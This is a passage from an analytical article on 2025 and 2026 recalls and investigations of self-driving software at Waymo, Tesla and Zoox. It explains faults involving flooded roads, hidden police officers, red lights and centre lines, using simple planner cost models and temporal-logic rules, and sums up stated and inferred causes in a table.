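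### The November recall and the vehicle count

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes (26E086) and one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a final remedy for the freeway recall, and its cars were staying off freeways in the meantime.

Reports differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488 for each, which is Waymo's whole driverless fleet with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and Wilkins gives a consistent "over 4,400". The Machine Record mentions a report that gives 3,871, but that is the figure for the June recall in both Waymo's June filing and NHTSA's (2026) acknowledgment letter. The June recall was smaller because it covered only the fifth-generation system and Waymo had fewer cars then. The similar figure of 3,791 is from a recall over flooded roads.

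### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo says the defect is that its cars "may slow but not stop" for such water on higher-speed roads.

The car had already detected the danger, so better detection would not have helped. Waymo states what the software did but not why. Most likely, the planner either had no rule against entering water that might be impassable or gave such a rule lower priority than something else. The problem was limited to higher-speed roads, which suggests the second explanation, since a car that stops on a fast road can be hit from behind, but this is an inference.

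Slowing down without stopping is also what a planner does when it trades risk against delay. Suppose a planner chooses the speed v at which to cross the water by minimising

a/v + b·v²

The first term is the cost of the time spent crossing, which grows as the car slows. The second is the risk, which in this simple model grows with the square of the speed. The lowest total is at

v = (a / 2b)^(1/3)

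This speed is never zero, however large b is. Weighting the risk eight times as heavily only halves the speed, so a car that would have crossed at 40 mph crosses at 20 mph. With 64 times the weight, it crosses at 10 mph.

Letting the planner wait doesn't necessarily help. At the best speed, the risk term is half as large as the time term. Crossing 30 metres of water at 5 m/s takes 6 seconds, so the total penalty is equivalent to 9 seconds of delay. A detour takes minutes and the water may take hours to drain, so the planner drives through it.

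The model's assumption about risk is wrong for deep water, which can float a car or stall it at any speed. A better risk estimate would make the planner less likely to choose to cross. A hard constraint is simpler, because it forbids entering water that may be impassable and leaves the planner to choose only between waiting, turning round and asking for help. Waymo has not disclosed whether its planner uses this kind of formula.

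Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operating domain, the set of roads and conditions in which its system may drive, but did not change this decision. The company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. All the affected cars had these restrictions on the day of the event, whereas the school bus update took almost two weeks to reach the whole fleet.

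The speed is a good reason to begin with such a restriction. But its protection depends on predicting where the water will be. A burst water main can flood a road in dry weather, and a car that reaches it would still have the same planner. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still being developed and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

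### When the police officer disappears from view

Waymo's other November recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer, but then something temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

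Together, these accounts suggest that the car stopped for the officer, lost sight of the signal and set off as if it no longer applied. If so, the rule lacked memory. A rule without memory might be:

G( officer visibly signals stop → stay stopped )

When a bus passes between the car and the officer, the condition on the left becomes false and the rule no longer keeps the car stopped. A 12-metre bus moving at 5 m/s blocks the view of a single point for 2.4 seconds. A planner that decides ten times a second would make 24 decisions in that time, and any of them could set the car moving, particularly if the light is green.

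The rule should instead keep the car stopped until somebody releases it:

G( officer signals stop → (stay stopped U released) )

U means "until", and "released" is true when the officer waves the car on or hands control back to the traffic lights. A timer would work less well. A car that remembers the signal for five seconds would wait while the bus passed, but would set off if a lorry blocked its view for ten. With the "until" rule, the car could wait forever if the officer leaves while hidden. After a while, it should ask a remote assistant, and stay where it is until the assistant confirms that the officer has gone.

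Uber's test car in Tempe similarly lost information when it discarded the pedestrian's movement history. Developers can test for both faults by hiding a person or a signal for a few seconds partway through a scene that the planner otherwise handles correctly.

### Tesla's red lights and Zoox's centre lines

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25012, into traffic violations by Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and by early December 2025 it had counted 80 violations.

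Some of the reports describe cars that drove through red lights, or stopped and then set off while the light was still red. In six of these cases, the car collided with another vehicle in the junction. The other reports describe cars that entered the oncoming lane, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road.

NHTSA did not give a cause when it opened the investigation. Some drivers complained that the car's display showed the wrong colour for the light, which suggests the car misread it. Several violations happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since made a change. The cluster suggests a local problem, such as an unusual arrangement of lights or an error in the map. Neither explanation covers every case, and a car that sets off early from a red light could have misread the light or given it too little weight.

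These violations differ from Tesla's rolling stops, which followed conditions that Tesla wrote on purpose. Nothing in the opening documents suggests that Tesla meant its cars to run red lights. The number of reports can't give a violation rate, because the human driver responsible for supervising the software may brake before the car crosses the line, and many drivers who do so will never file a complaint.

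Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, recalled the software of 332 vehicles in December 2025 because they could cross the yellow centre line near junctions or stop in front of oncoming traffic. It noticed the problem on 26 August, when a car made a wide right turn, partly entered the oncoming lane and stopped there. By 5 December Zoox had found 62 such events. It updated the software to correct the problem.

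Zoox said that these manoeuvres were common among human drivers but did not meet its own standards. A planner trained on recordings of human driving could learn the habit, but Zoox did not say that its planner had. A route planner that chooses its turning lane too late would also produce similar turns.

### Stated and inferred causes

The inferred causes below are the most plausible readings of the public accounts, and the companies' logs could overturn any of them.

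| Situation | Rule broken | Stated cause | Inferred cause | Repair | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Keep out of closed roads | Did not recognise closure signs | – | Better information on closures, then the June update | Yes, in the Bay Area |
| Waymo, Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Keep out of closed lanes | Wrong priority and/or failed recognition | Merging traffic pushed cars towards the cones | June update to recognition, ranking and speed | Yes, 11 events in October and November |
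| Waymo, closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Keep out of closed lanes | Failed to recognise and avoid them | Mostly recognition | No freeway driving; final remedy in development | Yes, three days after the 6 November update |
| Waymo, traffic break, November 2026 | Stay behind the police | None | Missing rule, failed recognition or wrong priority | No freeway driving | No repeat reported |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Do not enter impassable water | Slowed but did not stop | Missing rule or wrong priority | Narrower operating domain; final remedy in development in May | No repeat in the May filing |
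| Waymo, hidden officer | Obey hand signals | Officer temporarily hidden | Rule without memory | Software update, finished 6 November | No repeat reported |
| Tesla, red lights and wrong lanes | Stop at red; keep to the correct lane | None when the investigation opened | Recognition in some cases | A change at one Maryland junction | Reports rose from 58 to 80 by December 2025 |
| Zoox, centre lines, 2025 | Keep out of the oncoming lane | Software could cross the line near junctions | Late choice of lane, or habits learned from people | Software update | 62 events before the recall |
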